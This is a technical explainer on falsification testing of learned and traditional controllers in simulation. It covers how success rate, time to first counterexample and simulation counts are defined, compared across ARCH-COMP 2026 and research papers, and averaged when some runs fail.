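# Falsification metrics for AI controllers: success rate, time to first counterexample and number of simulations

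## How does falsification test a learned controller?

Falsification is a method of testing control systems in simulation. Engineers write down a requirement, such as that a car must always keep a safe distance from the car ahead. A search program called a falsifier then looks for a counterexample, which is an input that makes the simulated system violate the requirement. The method developed mainly around cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as cars, aircraft and pacemakers. Two of its standard tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, date from 2010 and 2011. Since 2017, a yearly competition called ARCH-COMP has compared falsifiers on a common set of models. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results.

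Neural networks have replaced some controllers that engineers used to design by hand, and testers now use falsification on them too. Because the search for a counterexample involves chance, testers run it many times and report three numbers: the share of runs that find a counterexample, the time to the first one, and the number of simulations needed to find it.

### The closed loop

A control system consists of a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical process, such as a car on a road or a steam condenser in a power station, and the controller issues commands to it. At each step the controller receives the plant's current state and computes a command, which changes the state the controller receives next. This cycle is called a closed loop. An outside input, such as the behaviour of other traffic, also affects the loop, and a falsifier varies this input. Testers have to run the whole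 loop because a slightly late braking command changes every state the controller receives afterwards.

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) collects nine industrial models of this kind from seven domains. One is an adaptive cruise control system, which should keep the car at the speed the driver has set while the gap to the car ahead exceeds the safe distance, and otherwise match that car's speed. The outside input is the acceleration of the car ahead.

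The original model has a traditional controller, which engineers designed from control theory. It uses model predictive control, which predicts the motion of both cars over a short period and picks the acceleration with the best predicted outcome. Several of the other models use PID control, which computes its command from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

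Song and colleagues replaced these controllers with neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The network sends commands to the simulated plant, a reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the network towards higher scores. Labels such as DDPG, TD3 and PPO in their results name the training algorithm. For cruise control, the reward function penalises a gap below the safe distance and gives a higher score the closer the car comes to the set speed. The plant and the outside input stay the same as with the old controller.

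A high reward does not guarantee that the controller meets the requirement. The reward adds a term for distance to a term for speed, so a network can earn a good total while doing badly on one of them. Training also hasn't covered every possible manoeuvre of the car ahead. Testers therefore have to search for manoeuvres that make the controller violate the requirement, and simulation is the natural place to do this. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* that formal proof may be impossible for systems this complex, and that real-world testing may be dangerous during development.

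### From a requirement to a number

"Keep a safe distance" is too vague for a computer to check. Testers therefore write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its elementary statements compare a quantity with a threshold. Its temporal operators attach a time interval to such statements (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). "Always" means the statement holds at every moment of the interval, and "eventually" means it holds at at least one moment.

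The main cruise-control requirement in Song and colleagues uses the "always" operator to require that, from 0 to 50 seconds, the gap is at least the safe distance. Another requirement nests "eventually" inside "always", so that whenever the gap drops below the safe distance plus a margin of 0.2, it must rise back above that threshold within one second.

STL can return a plain yes or no. For a search that is poor guidance, since almost every input gives "yes" and all the yeses look alike. So falsifiers use a second reading of the formula, which returns a number, the robustness value. A few rules produce it:

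- For "x is at least c", the value is x − c. For "x is at most c", it is c − x.
- For "A and B", take the smaller of the two values. For "A or B", take the larger.
- For "not A", change the sign.
- For "always A", take the smallest value of A over the interval. For "eventually A", take the largest.

The minimum suits "always" because one bad moment violates the requirement, and the maximum suits "eventually" because one good moment satisfies it. A positive value means that the system met the requirement, a negative value means that it violated the requirement, and zero is inconclusive. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) points out that this style of falsification depends on this link between the sign and the outcome.

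This example applies the cruise-control requirement to two traces. The figures are invented, and the safe distance is fixed at 20 metres for simplicity.

| Time (s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A: gap (m) | 45 | 38 | 29 | 23 | 27 | 34 | |
| Trace A: gap − 20 | 25 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 14 | **3** |
| Trace B: gap (m) | 45 | 36 | 25 | 18 | 22 | 31 | |
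| Trace B: gap − 20 | 25 | 16 | 5 | −2 | 2 | 11 | **−2** |

Trace A has a robustness value of 3: the car met the requirement with 3 metres to spare at the worst moment. Trace B has a value of −2, so the input behind it is a counterexample, even though the gap was wide enough at five of the six moments. Now add a second requirement, that the gap must eventually reach 40 metres. On trace B its margins run from 5 down to −22, the largest is 5, and the car meets it. Join the two requirements with "and" and the value is the smaller of −2 and 5, which is −2 again. (Real traces are much finer. The competition's models use a time step of a hundredth of a second.)

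The number doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts. A gap that dips 2 metres too low for an instant scores the same as one that stays 2 metres too low for half a minute. The number also depends on the units. Suppose a requirement combines a limit on engine speed, in revolutions per minute, with a limit on road speed, in km/h. A margin of 300 revolutions per minute may be tight and a margin of 20 km/h comfortable, but the minimum is 20, so nothing directs the search towards the engine limit. Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem, and ForeSee, one of the competing tools, was built largely to avoid it.

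### The search loop

Before a search can start, testers also have to reduce each input signal to a short list of numbers, called the input parameterisation. The acceleration of the car ahead over 50 seconds, for example, could follow infinitely many curves. Testers usually fix the signal's value at a few points in time and fill in the rest by a rule.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through an example from the competition in which the speed of a car with an automatic gearbox must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Seven values describe the throttle and three describe the brake, so each candidate input is a list of ten numbers. With the brake off and full throttle at only the first three points, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds and the robustness value is about 0.4. The car passes 120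 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies. Full throttle at all seven points brings the speed to 120.2 at 20 seconds. The robustness value is then about −0.2, so that input is a counterexample.

A run, meaning one complete search, goes as follows in the basic algorithm that Song and colleagues describe:

1. The falsifier proposes an input, typically at random to begin with.
2. The simulator runs the closed loop on that input and returns the trace.
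3. A monitoring program computes the robustness value of the trace.
4. If the value is negative, the run stops and returns the input as a counterexample.
5. If not, the falsifier stores the input with its value and proposes another, until the budget is spent.

The budget is the maximum number of simulations or amount of time that testers allow for a run. Song and colleagues set it at 300 simulations, and the 2026 competition set it at 1,500.

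The falsifier in this loop needs only inputs and the resulting traces, not the controller's internals, so testers can apply an unmodified tool from 2010 to a neural network. The search therefore makes no use of the network's structure, and Song and colleagues suspect that better tests of learned controllers will have to. The loop also stops at any violation, so a counterexample might be a manoeuvre that thousands of drivers perform every day or one that no driver ever would. Corso and colleagues treat finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks from falsification.

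### How the falsifier picks the next input

Falsifiers differ mainly in the fifth step. All of them have difficulty minimizing the robustness value because its nested minimums and maximums create sharp corners and many separate dips, and a simulator does not normally provide a gradient. Most methods therefore search using only the robustness values.

Uniform random sampling draws inputs evenly from the permitted range without using earlier results, which makes it the usual baseline. Simulated annealing changes the current input at random and keeps the change if the robustness value falls. It sometimes keeps a change that raises the value, but less often as the run goes on. Nelder-Mead keeps a small set of inputs, one more than the number of input variables, and repeatedly replaces the worst of them, usually with a point on the opposite side of the others. CMA-ES draws a batch of inputs from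 a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest values. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the results so far, then simulates an input whose predicted value is low, or uncertain enough that a low value remains plausible.

The 2026 competitors use most of these methods. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, ForeSee uses CMA-ES, and Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python successor to S-TaLiRo, uses a form of Bayesian optimisation. Other entrants depart further from classical optimisation. ARIsTEO builds a surrogate model, a faster approximation of the simulator, then searches it for failures and checks any it finds on the simulator itself. CRLFal trains a second reinforcement-learning agent to produce inputs that make the controller fail.

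Other falsifiers use large language models. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues prompt one with the requirement, the signal names and the recent results, and ask it for the next list of numbers to simulate. On six of 21 competition requirements, its first proposal was a counterexample in every run. A numerical optimiser has no information to guide its first simulation, whereas a language model can take a strong hint from the word "throttle" beside a speed limit.

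### Why testers repeat the search

Two runs of the same falsifier on the same controller usually diverge from the first proposal. The chance lies in the search. A trained network with fixed weights, in a simulator without random noise, produces the same trace every time it meets the same input, but the falsifier draws different inputs on each run, and an early lucky draw can lead one run to a violation that another never comes near. (The controller can add chance of its own. Song and colleagues also built controllers that switch at random between a network and a traditional design.)

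One run is therefore weak evidence. On the traditional cruise control in that study, CMA-ES found a counterexample in 16 of 30 runs, so a single run would have had about an even chance of finding one. Song and colleagues repeated every search 30 times, while the competition's organizers ask for ten repetitions.

The success rate is the share of falsification runs that end in a counterexample. Papers usually call it the falsification rate, or FR. It measures how reliably the search succeeds within its budget, not how quickly.

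The time to first counterexample is wall-clock time from the start of a run. It includes both the simulations and the falsifier's own computation between them, so it depends on the hardware. Because entrants to the competition use their own machines, the competition does not rank tools by time.

The simulation count is the number of simulations a run uses up to and including its first counterexample. It can be compared across computers, and when each simulation is slow, it reflects most of the run's computing time. It leaves out the time the falsifier takes to choose inputs, which is negligible for random sampling but can be substantial for a tool that queries a language model before every simulation. If a run uses its whole budget without finding a counterexample, its time to first counterexample and simulation count are unknown, except that both would have been larger than what the run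 used.

### Scoring the falsifier and scoring the controller

The same three numbers serve two purposes, and a good score for one is a bad score for the other.

ARCH-COMP scores falsifiers by running different tools on the same models and requirements. The best tools find a violation in every run and need few simulations to do so. To score controllers instead, testers fix the falsifier, budget, requirement and permitted inputs, and vary the controller. Finding a violation in ten out of ten runs is then the worst possible result for the controller, while a high simulation count is a mildly good sign because the violation took longer to find.

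Song and colleagues use falsification results to judge both the falsifiers and the controllers. They first compare four falsifiers on traditional and learned controllers and conclude that the existing tools are not effective enough on the learned ones. Later they run the same falsifiers on hybrids of the two kinds of controller, and count it in a hybrid's favour when the falsifiers find counterexamples less often.

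A success rate of zero can thus be evidence of a weak tool in one table and of a sound controller in the next. The paper partly resolves this by classing a system as falsifiable once any of the four falsifiers has made it violate the requirement, so a tool that scores zero on such a system has missed a violation that exists. If all four score zero, the success rates don't show whether the controller always meets the requirement or the searches missed the inputs that would make it fail.

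## How are the three numbers defined, and what counts as one simulation?

Suppose a tester runs a falsifier n times on the same controller and requirement, with a budget of B simulations per run, and k of the runs find a counterexample. For each successful run i, let Nᵢ be the number of simulations it used, including the one that produced the counterexample, and let Tᵢ be its wall-clock time. The usual definitions are then:

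- Success rate (FR) = k / n.
- Mean simulation count = the sum of the Nᵢ over the k successful runs, divided by k.
- Median simulation count = the middle value of those k numbers, or the midpoint of the two middle values if k is even.
- Mean time = the sum of the Tᵢ over the k successful runs, divided by k.

The success rate uses all n runs, while the averages use only the k successful ones, because a failed run has no simulation count. Peltomäki and Porres (2025) present a falsifier called OGAN in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*. They write the result of a failed run as B⁺ and call it censored, a term from medical statistics. They also warn that a falsifier that rarely succeeds can still have a low mean, so readers should always look at the mean and the success rate together. If k is zero, most papers print a dash for the averages.

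Suppose a falsification method is run five times, with a budget of 300 simulations per run. Four runs find a counterexample, after 12, 40, 41 and 227 simulations, and the fifth finds none. The success rate is 80%. Among the four successful runs, the mean count is 80 simulations and the median is 40.5. The run that took 227 simulations raises the mean to about twice the median.

Gaps of this size occur in real results too. In the 2026 competition, GLLMPro, a falsifier that gets its inputs from a large language model, found a counterexample in all ten runs on one requirement for the automatic gearbox. Its mean was 350.8 simulations and its median 140.5. The median is the better estimate of how many simulations an ordinary run takes, but the mean is more useful for estimating the total over many runs.

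### Which runs went into the average?

Song and colleagues define the success rate but don't say whether their average times and simulation counts include failed runs. Their results indicate that the averages cover only successful runs. On the cruise control trained with DDPG, the Nelder-Mead search found a counterexample in one run out of 30, with a mean simulation count of 144.0. If the average included the 29 failed runs at the full budget of 300 simulations each, those runs would contribute 8,700 simulations, and the mean over 30 runs would be at least 290. So 144 must be the count from the one successful run.

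The same kind of check reveals an inconsistency in the competition's results. Khandait and colleagues state that their means and medians cover successful runs only. But for a requirement on a model of five cars driving in a line, they report one success, a mean of 1,387.3 simulations and a median of 1,500 for ConBO-LS, a form of Bayesian optimisation in the tool Ψ-TaLiRo. With only one successful run, the mean and median would be the same whole number.

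The figures fit if each of the nine failed runs was counted as 1,500 simulations. The successful run would then have used 373, which brings the total to 13,873 and the mean over ten runs to 1387.3. A reader who takes 1387.3 as the count for the successful run will think it succeeded near the end of the budget, when it probably succeeded about a quarter of the way through. Another ConBO-LS entry, for the gearbox model's speed limit, shows five successes with a mean of 1131.7. The mean of five whole numbers can only end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8, so this figure is probably also an average over all ten runs.

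### The competition's protocol and three others

ARCH-COMP 2026 told each team to run its tool ten times on every requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. For every run, the teams submitted the input signal, whether they expected it to violate the requirement, and the robustness value if they had one. The organizers then calculated the number of successes out of ten and the mean and median simulation counts. They also report a second success count, which includes only the inputs that an independent checking program confirmed. Each table includes the uniform random baseline.

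Some entries did not use the common budget. CRLFal, the reinforcement-learning tool, was limited to 100 simulations, while Part-X, another of Ψ-TaLiRo's algorithms, had 2,000. Equal success rates can therefore reflect different budgets. On the requirement where ConBO-LS succeeded once, CRLFal and ForeSee both found a counterexample in eight runs out of ten, but CRLFal's two failures came after 100 simulations each and ForeSee's after 1,500. CRLFal's mean count was 43.6 and ForeSee's was 522.8, a large gap, although CRLFal's mean could not have exceeded 100 with its smaller budget.

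Ten runs may also not provide ten independent results. FalCAuN learns a simplified model of the system and checks that model for violations. For every requirement it falsified, its mean and median simulation counts are the same whole number, such as 448 for the gearbox speed limit. Most likely, its search involved no chance and all ten runs were identical, in which case its "10 out of 10" is the result of a single run.

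Researchers outside the competition use similar measures but different numbers of runs and different budgets. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) describe the tool FlexiFal and limit each run by time instead of by number of simulations.

| Work | Runs | Budget per run | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khandait and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | 1,500 simulations | Successes out of 10; mean and median count |
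| Song and colleagues | 30 | 300 simulations | Successes out of 30; mean count; mean time |
| Kundu and colleagues | 10 | 1 hour and 6 GB of memory | Successes out of 10; mean time |
| Peltomäki and Porres | 10 | 1,500 simulations | Success rate with a 95% interval; mean count |

With a time limit, even the success rate depends on the computer, because a faster machine can run more simulations in the same time. If the limit is on the number of simulations instead, a slower computer takes longer but can still run just as many.

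Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For seven successes out of ten, Peltomäki and Porres give a 95% interval from 42% to 93%. For ten out of ten, their interval runs from 100% to 100%, because their formula estimates uncertainty from the variation between runs, and here there is none. That interval can't be right as a statement of uncertainty, since a falsifier with a true success rate of 75% would succeed ten times in a row in about one series out of 18.

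### What goes into the count

In the simplest case, one simulation is one complete execution of the closed loop on one input. Even these simulations differ in size. The competition's pacemaker model runs for 10 simulated seconds and its five-car model for 100, both with a time step of 0.01 seconds, so a pacemaker simulation has 1,000 steps and a five-car simulation has 10,000. Simulation counts are therefore useful for comparing two tools on the same model, but much less useful for comparisons between models.

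The tools also do different amounts of work outside the simulator, and the count leaves that work out.

**Surrogate searches.** ARIsTEO is designed for models that take hours to simulate once. It runs the real simulator once to build a surrogate model, then only to check the failures it finds in the surrogate. If a failure is not real, ARIsTEO uses the new trace to improve the surrogate and searches again.

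In the competition, ARIsTEO was limited to 1,500 runs on the simulator and another 1,500 on the surrogate. Khandait and colleagues don't state which of these runs the published count covers, but the figures suggest it covers only those on the simulator. ARIsTEO's median is 2 on one requirement for an engine's fuel control. One run to build the surrogate and one to check a failure would already make 2, so a count that included the search on the surrogate would be higher. Leaving out the surrogate runs is reasonable when a simulation takes hours, because they add almost nothing to the total time, but they could be a considerable share of the work when a simulation takes a second or less.

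FlexiFal's reported time includes preparation for only one of its two variants. The neural variant, NNFal, trains a neural network to imitate the whole closed loop. It then uses other researchers' methods for attacking or verifying neural networks to find an input that makes the imitation fail, and checks that input on the simulator. Kundu and colleagues train the network in advance and leave training out of the reported time, because the same network can serve for many requirements. The other variant, DTFal, uses a decision tree, which predicts the robustness value through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Each requirement needs its own tree, so the reported time includes the preparation.

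On one requirement for the five-car model, NNFal took 23.7 seconds on average, about a quarter of DTFal's 95.3 seconds, but this excludes the 743 seconds spent generating its training data and the 0.7 hours spent training its network. With these included, NNFal took almost an hour to find its first counterexample. It saves about 72 seconds per requirement, so it would need roughly 45 requirements of this kind to make up the preparation time. Kundu and colleagues test six on this model, and NNFal can handle only two of them. A simulation count that starts after the training also leaves out every simulation that produced the training data.

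ConBO-LS can run up to 1,500 simulations in total for the competition's ten gearbox requirements, while a tool that starts afresh on each requirement can run up to 15,000 in one attempt at all ten. ConBO-LS joins the requirements with "and", searches for an input that violates the combination, removes any requirement it has falsified, and continues with the rest.

This can save a lot of work, because one simulated drive can test all ten requirements. But it also makes a failure to find a violation weaker evidence. When teams could choose the shape of the input signals, ConBO-LS found no violation of the gearbox speed limit in ten runs. Those runs weren't devoted to the speed limit alone, so the result is weaker evidence than ten failures by a tool that spent 1,500 simulations on only that requirement.

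GLLMPro prompts its language model, a version of GPT-5, for up to eight inputs at a time. It discards any proposal that is malformed, breaks the input limits or repeats an earlier one. It counts only the inputs it simulates, which is a fair count of simulations, but the competition's tables don't show how many queries the tool made, how long they took or what they cost.

On the gearbox speed limit with the fixed input format, GLLMPro needed one simulation in every run, compared with a mean of 30.7 for CRLFal. The count doesn't adjust for prior knowledge, and GPT-5 had already learned a great deal about cars from its training data. That data may have included earlier competition reports, which have been online since 2017.

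**Partial simulations.** In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) test a self-driving car that uses a neural network controller to avoid obstacles. Their method makes a small change to the surroundings and updates the car's path without simulating the whole drive again. These updates vary in length, so the number of simulations is a poor measure of the work. For a neural network controller, Elimelech and colleagues suggest counting how many times the network computes a command.

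Suppose a controller issues ten commands per second for 50 seconds, so a full simulation needs 500 network computations. If a change affects only the last 10 seconds, the update needs 100. Five such updates need as many network computations as one full simulation, but a tester who counted each update as a simulation would report five. Counting network computations solves this problem as long as running the network takes up most of the simulation time. If the simulator spends most of its time on physics or on producing camera images, the number of network computations is a poor guide to how long a test takes.

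### Tuning for each requirement

The simulation count also excludes the hours people spent studying a problem before the official runs. ATheNA adds a second score to the robustness value, which its team wrote by hand for each requirement after studying the model. For the gearbox speed limit, this score rewards inputs that keep the throttle high and the brake low. On two other gearbox requirements, the team gave the robustness value a weight of zero, so the search followed only the handwritten score. Engineers who know their own system could reasonably do the same, but the simulation count then depends on the team's insight as well as the search algorithm. Even with that insight, ATheNA found no counterexample for the speed limit in any of its runs.

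The decision-tree variant of FlexiFal begins each run by simulating a batch of random inputs, and the size of that batch largely determines the simulation count. Kundu and colleagues chose the batch size for each requirement by trial and error, looking for the smallest batch that still led to a counterexample. On one fuel-control requirement, the mean count was 21 in their paper and 170 in the 2026 competition. A difference this large for the same tool probably comes from the settings. Neither figure includes the simulations used to find good settings.

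Peltomäki and Porres used one set-up for OGAN on every problem, but they chose its learning rates, which control how quickly its neural networks adjust, by comparing performance across all the benchmark problems. This is a much weaker form of tuning than adjusting OGAN for each problem, but its results still come partly from problems used to tune it. Teams in the competition agreed that their input settings should be "reasonable" and should not build in knowledge of the solution, and they left the rest to common sense.

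Tuning the falsifier also makes controllers harder to score. If a team tunes it to one controller and then runs it unchanged on another, the second controller may get a higher simulation count simply because the falsifier fits it less well.

### Wall-clock time and simulated time

The time to first counterexample is how long the falsifier takes to find a simulated drive in which the car gets too close to the one ahead. It can be mistaken for the moment in the drive when this happens. Suppose the falsifier finds a 50-second drive in which the gap first falls below the safe distance at 30 seconds. If the search took two minutes, the time to first counterexample is two minutes, and if it took two days, it is two days. The violation happens 30 seconds into the drive in both cases.

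Some violations don't occur at one obvious moment. If a car must reach a certain speed within 20 seconds and doesn't, the failure becomes certain only when the 20 seconds are over.

The share of wall-clock time spent on simulation varies widely. For Part-X, Khandait and colleagues report shares from 39% on a model of a fighter jet's ground-avoidance system to 96% on one of the five-car requirements. On the jet model, a simulation count would leave out more than half of the computing time.

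The competition doesn't rank tools by time because its teams use different computers and different versions of MATLAB and Simulink, the software that runs the models. Teams could choose whether to submit times. The organizers would like to bring back the ratio of simulation time to total time for all tools, once they have agreed on an exact definition. This ratio depends less on the computer than a time in seconds does, although it would still change on a machine that speeds up the simulator more than the search.

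Song and colleagues could report times because they ran all their falsification experiments on the same type of rented server, but the times still depend on the tool. On an automated parking system with a learned controller, the first simulation was a counterexample in every run, so all four falsifiers have a mean simulation count of exactly 1. That single simulation took 41.5 or 51.6 seconds with Breach, depending on the search algorithm, and 112.5 or 115.9 seconds with S-TaLiRo. The controller, the requirement and the number of simulations were the same, so most of the extra minute must come from the tools.

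### A lane-keeping example

The controller also affects the time, and this matters most when testers use the numbers to score controllers. One system in that study is a lane-keeping assistant, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. The requirement limits how far the car may drift during 15 seconds. The traditional controller uses model predictive control, and one of the learned controllers was trained with an algorithm called SAC. The Nelder-Mead search found a counterexample in all 30 runs on both controllers, so the averages include every run.

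| Lane-keeping controller | Successes | Mean simulation count | Mean time | Time per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 30 of 30 | 75.4 | 636.9 s | 8.4 s |
| Learned (SAC) | 30 of 30 | 54.0 | 60.5 s | 1.1 s |

The last column is the mean time divided by the mean simulation count. Falsifying the traditional controller took 1.4 times as many simulations as falsifying the learned one, but 10.5 times as much wall-clock time. Almost all of the difference in time arose because each simulation took about 7.5 times as long with the traditional controller.

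The extra time probably comes from model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem each time it issues a command, whereas a trained network only passes the current state through its layers. The Nelder-Mead search doesn't explain the difference, because the traditional controller was also slower with each of the other three falsifiers, taking between 8.5 and 8.8 seconds per simulation compared with between 0.8 and 1.9 for the SAC-trained controller.

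The longer time therefore doesn't show that the traditional controller is safer. An engineer could double its time to first counterexample by making its code run half as fast, without changing how the car steers. The simulation count is a better measure of how well these two controllers resist the search, and it shows only a modest advantage for the traditional one. Wall-clock time is useful for estimating how long each controller will take to test.

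Differences in simulation time would also distort a comparison that gave each run a fixed amount of time. In one hour, this search could try about 430 inputs on the traditional controller and about 3,200 on the learned one. If both controllers failed on equally rare inputs, the search would have a higher success rate on the learned one because it had tested more inputs.

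## How should repeated runs be averaged when some find nothing?

Song and colleagues ran the search algorithms Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES on the cruise control whose neural network they had trained with TD3. Each algorithm had 30 runs of up to 300 simulations to find a drive in which the gap fell below the safe distance. Nelder-Mead succeeded in 25 runs, with a mean of 107.9 simulations, while CMA-ES succeeded in 16, with a mean of 30.8.

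Nelder-Mead has the higher success rate, 83% against 53%, but CMA-ES has a mean 3.5 times lower. A tester choosing between them needs a single measure that accounts for failed runs.

### Why the mean over successes misleads

The two means cover different kinds of runs. The CMA-ES mean covers only the 16 runs that found a counterexample and leaves out 14 runs that used 300 simulations each without finding one.

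A third falsifier could match CMA-ES exactly on those 16 runs and also find a counterexample in nine of the other 14, after 245 simulations each. It would never do worse than CMA-ES and would often do better, yet its mean over successes would be 107.9, the same as Nelder-Mead's. The published averages therefore don't show whether Nelder-Mead was slower than CMA-ES at all. It may have been just as fast on its 16 quickest runs and also succeeded on nine slow ones that CMA-ES would have failed.

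Averaging only the successful runs can hide how rare violations are. Suppose one permitted input in a million violates the requirement. Uniform random sampling will need a million simulations on average to find one. With a budget of 300, almost every run will fail, but a success is about equally likely at any point in the run, so the mean number of simulations over successful runs will be about 150. It would still be about 150 if only one input in a billion violated the requirement.

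The same thing happens in published results. Peltomäki and Porres compare tools from the 2023 competition on the gearbox speed limit, where NNFal succeeded in two of ten runs with a mean of 1.5 simulations, and FalCAuN succeeded in all ten with a mean of 130.1. In their own experiments, one requirement forbids the car's speed from staying between 50 and 60 throughout the period from 10 to 30 seconds. Random sampling found a counterexample in 6 of 50 runs with a mean of 68.2 simulations, and OGAN found one in 24 of 50 with a mean of 159.2. Random sampling looks better if we compare only the means, although it succeeded in a quarter as many runs.

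The failed runs missing from these averages are censored, meaning the tester knows only that each would have needed more simulations than the budget allowed. Leaving them out of the average discards that information. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. *Too much information*, a study of programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, treats a solver run that was stopped early as censored. *Run2Survive* (2020), on choosing the best algorithm for a given problem, describes censored data as partial information.

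### The cost of restarting until a run succeeds

One way to combine the two numbers is to ask what a tester would pay for one counterexample. Suppose the tester starts a run, gives up after B simulations if it finds nothing, and starts again with fresh random numbers until a run succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability r, the average number of failed runs before the first success is (1 − r)/r. Each of them costs B simulations. The successful run at the end costs m simulations on average, where m is the mean over successes. So

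expected simulations per counterexample = m + ((1 − r)/r) · B

Nelder-Mead had five failures and 25 successes, so (1 − r)/r is 0.2 and the expected number of simulations per counterexample is 107.9 + 0.2 × 300, or about 168. CMA-ES had 14 failures and 16 successes, which gives 30.8 + 0.875 × 300, or about 293. Nelder-Mead now ranks ahead of CMA-ES, reversing the order of the published means. Dividing the total number of simulations in an algorithm's 30 runs by the number of counterexamples it found gives the same result.

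The formula gives about 2,268 simulations for random sampling and 484 for OGAN on the requirement for speeds between 50 and 60. On the gearbox speed limit, NNFal's figure rises from 1.5 to about 6,000 simulations if each of its failed runs used the full 1,500.

Researchers in numerical optimisation call this measure expected runtime, or ERT. Hansen of INRIA defines it through simulated restarts and warns that the rule for ending unsuccessful runs can be critical.

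The cruise-control example supports his point. The 16 successful CMA-ES runs used about 493 simulations in total, so at most four took more than 100. If the tester had stopped every run at 100 simulations instead of 300, then in the worst case consistent with the published mean, 12 runs would have succeeded and 18 would have failed. That works out to about 157 simulations per counterexample, slightly fewer than Nelder-Mead's 168. Nelder-Mead might also do better with a shorter budget, but its mean is not enough to tell. The figure of 293 therefore applies to CMA-ES with a budget of 300, which was a poor choice for it.

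With uniform random sampling, the expected number of simulations needed to find a counterexample is 1/p for any budget, where p is the chance that an input violates the requirement. Restarting makes no difference because p is the same for every new input. Other searches use earlier results to choose new inputs. A restart discards those results, but it also lets a search leave a part of the input space where it was stuck.

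The formula also allows a fair comparison between tools with different budgets. CRLFal and ForeSee each had eight successes and two failures on the same five-car requirement, so the formula adds a quarter of each tool's budget to its mean. CRLFal's mean rises from 43.6 to 68.6 with a budget of 100, and ForeSee's rises from 522.8 to 897.8 with a budget of 1,500. CRLFal's lead was therefore not a product of its small budget.

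The formula holds only if the runs are independent and each restart gives a new search. A tool with no randomness that fails once would fail the same way on every restart. The formula also gives an infinite estimate when an algorithm never succeeds, because r is then zero.

With very few successes, the estimate is finite but too imprecise to be of much use. On the cruise control trained with DDPG, Nelder-Mead succeeded in one of 30 runs, after 144 simulations. The formula gives 8,844 simulations per counterexample, about 53 times as many as for the TD3 controller, although the published means are fairly close, at 144.0 for DDPG and 107.9 for TD3. This difference is strong evidence that the DDPG controller was harder to falsify with this search. But one success in 30 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.08% to 17%, so the true number of simulations per counterexample could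 be anywhere from 1,600 to 350,000.

### Giving each failed run a value

For testers who will make one run and stop whatever the result, the relevant measure is the average number of simulations per run, with each failed run counted as using the full budget. This average is 140 for Nelder-Mead and 156 for CMA-ES. Statisticians call it a restricted mean because it covers the search only up to the budget. The competition's puzzling figure of 1,387.3 for a single success by ConBO-LS appears to be a mean of this kind.

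The restricted mean measures the effort spent. It underestimates the number of simulations needed to find a counterexample, because a failed run would have needed more than 300 simulations. It also can't be compared across budgets, because a tool that always fails scores 100 with a budget of 100 and 1,500 with a budget of 1,500.

A penalised average instead counts each failed run as a multiple of the budget. People who compare solvers for logic problems often use twice the limit (PAR2) or ten times the limit (PAR10). In the cruise-control example, the choice of penalty doesn't affect the order, because Nelder-Mead comes out ahead whenever a failure counts as more than 245 simulations, and every failed run used 300.

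The choice of averaging method can change which falsifier ranks first. Suppose two invented falsifiers each have a budget of 300 simulations per run. The first succeeds in nine runs out of ten, after 290 simulations on average, and the second in eight out of ten, after 50. PAR10, which counts a failed run as ten times the budget, gives 561 for the first and 640 for the second, so the first ranks better. With restarts, however, the first needs about 323 simulations per counterexample and the second only 125. A tester who can simply start another run has little reason to penalize failed runs as heavily as PAR10 does.

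| Measure | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Treatment of a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 107.9 | 30.8 | Left out |
| Restricted mean | 139.9 | 156.4 | Counts as 300 |
| PAR2 | 189.9 | 296.4 | Counts as 600 |
| PAR10 | 589.9 | 1,416.4 | Counts as 3,000 |
| Expected cost with restarts | 167.9 | 293.3 | Costs 300, then a new run starts |

If at least 16 of the 30 runs succeed, the tester can compute the median over all of them without inventing a value for the failures. The tester lists the successful runs from fastest to slowest, puts the failures at the end, and takes the midpoint of the 15th and 16th values. Both values come from successful runs, so the median doesn't depend on how long the failed runs would have taken.

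For CMA-ES, the 15th and 16th runs are its two slowest successes. With one success fewer, the 16th run would have been a failure and the median unknown. The median over all runs is a good summary for a falsifier that succeeds most of the time, but CMA-ES succeeds just often enough on this controller to have one. Khandait and colleagues report a different number, the median over successful runs.

### Survival curves

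A survival curve shows when the successes came, which a single average cannot. For each number of simulations t, it gives the share of runs that need more than t simulations to find a counterexample. It starts at 1, because no run has succeeded yet, and drops at every success. The name comes from medicine, where the curve shows the share of patients still alive. In falsification, the requirement survives until the search finds a violation.

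The standard way to draw the curve from censored data is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. At each count i where at least one run succeeds, let nᵢ be the number of runs still searching just before and dᵢ the number that succeed at exactly i. The estimate multiplies the curve's height by 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ. The five invented runs from the previous chapter, one of which failed, give these steps:

| Simulation | Runs still searching | Successes | Multiply by | Height of the curve |
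|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 41 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.40 |
| 227 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.20 |

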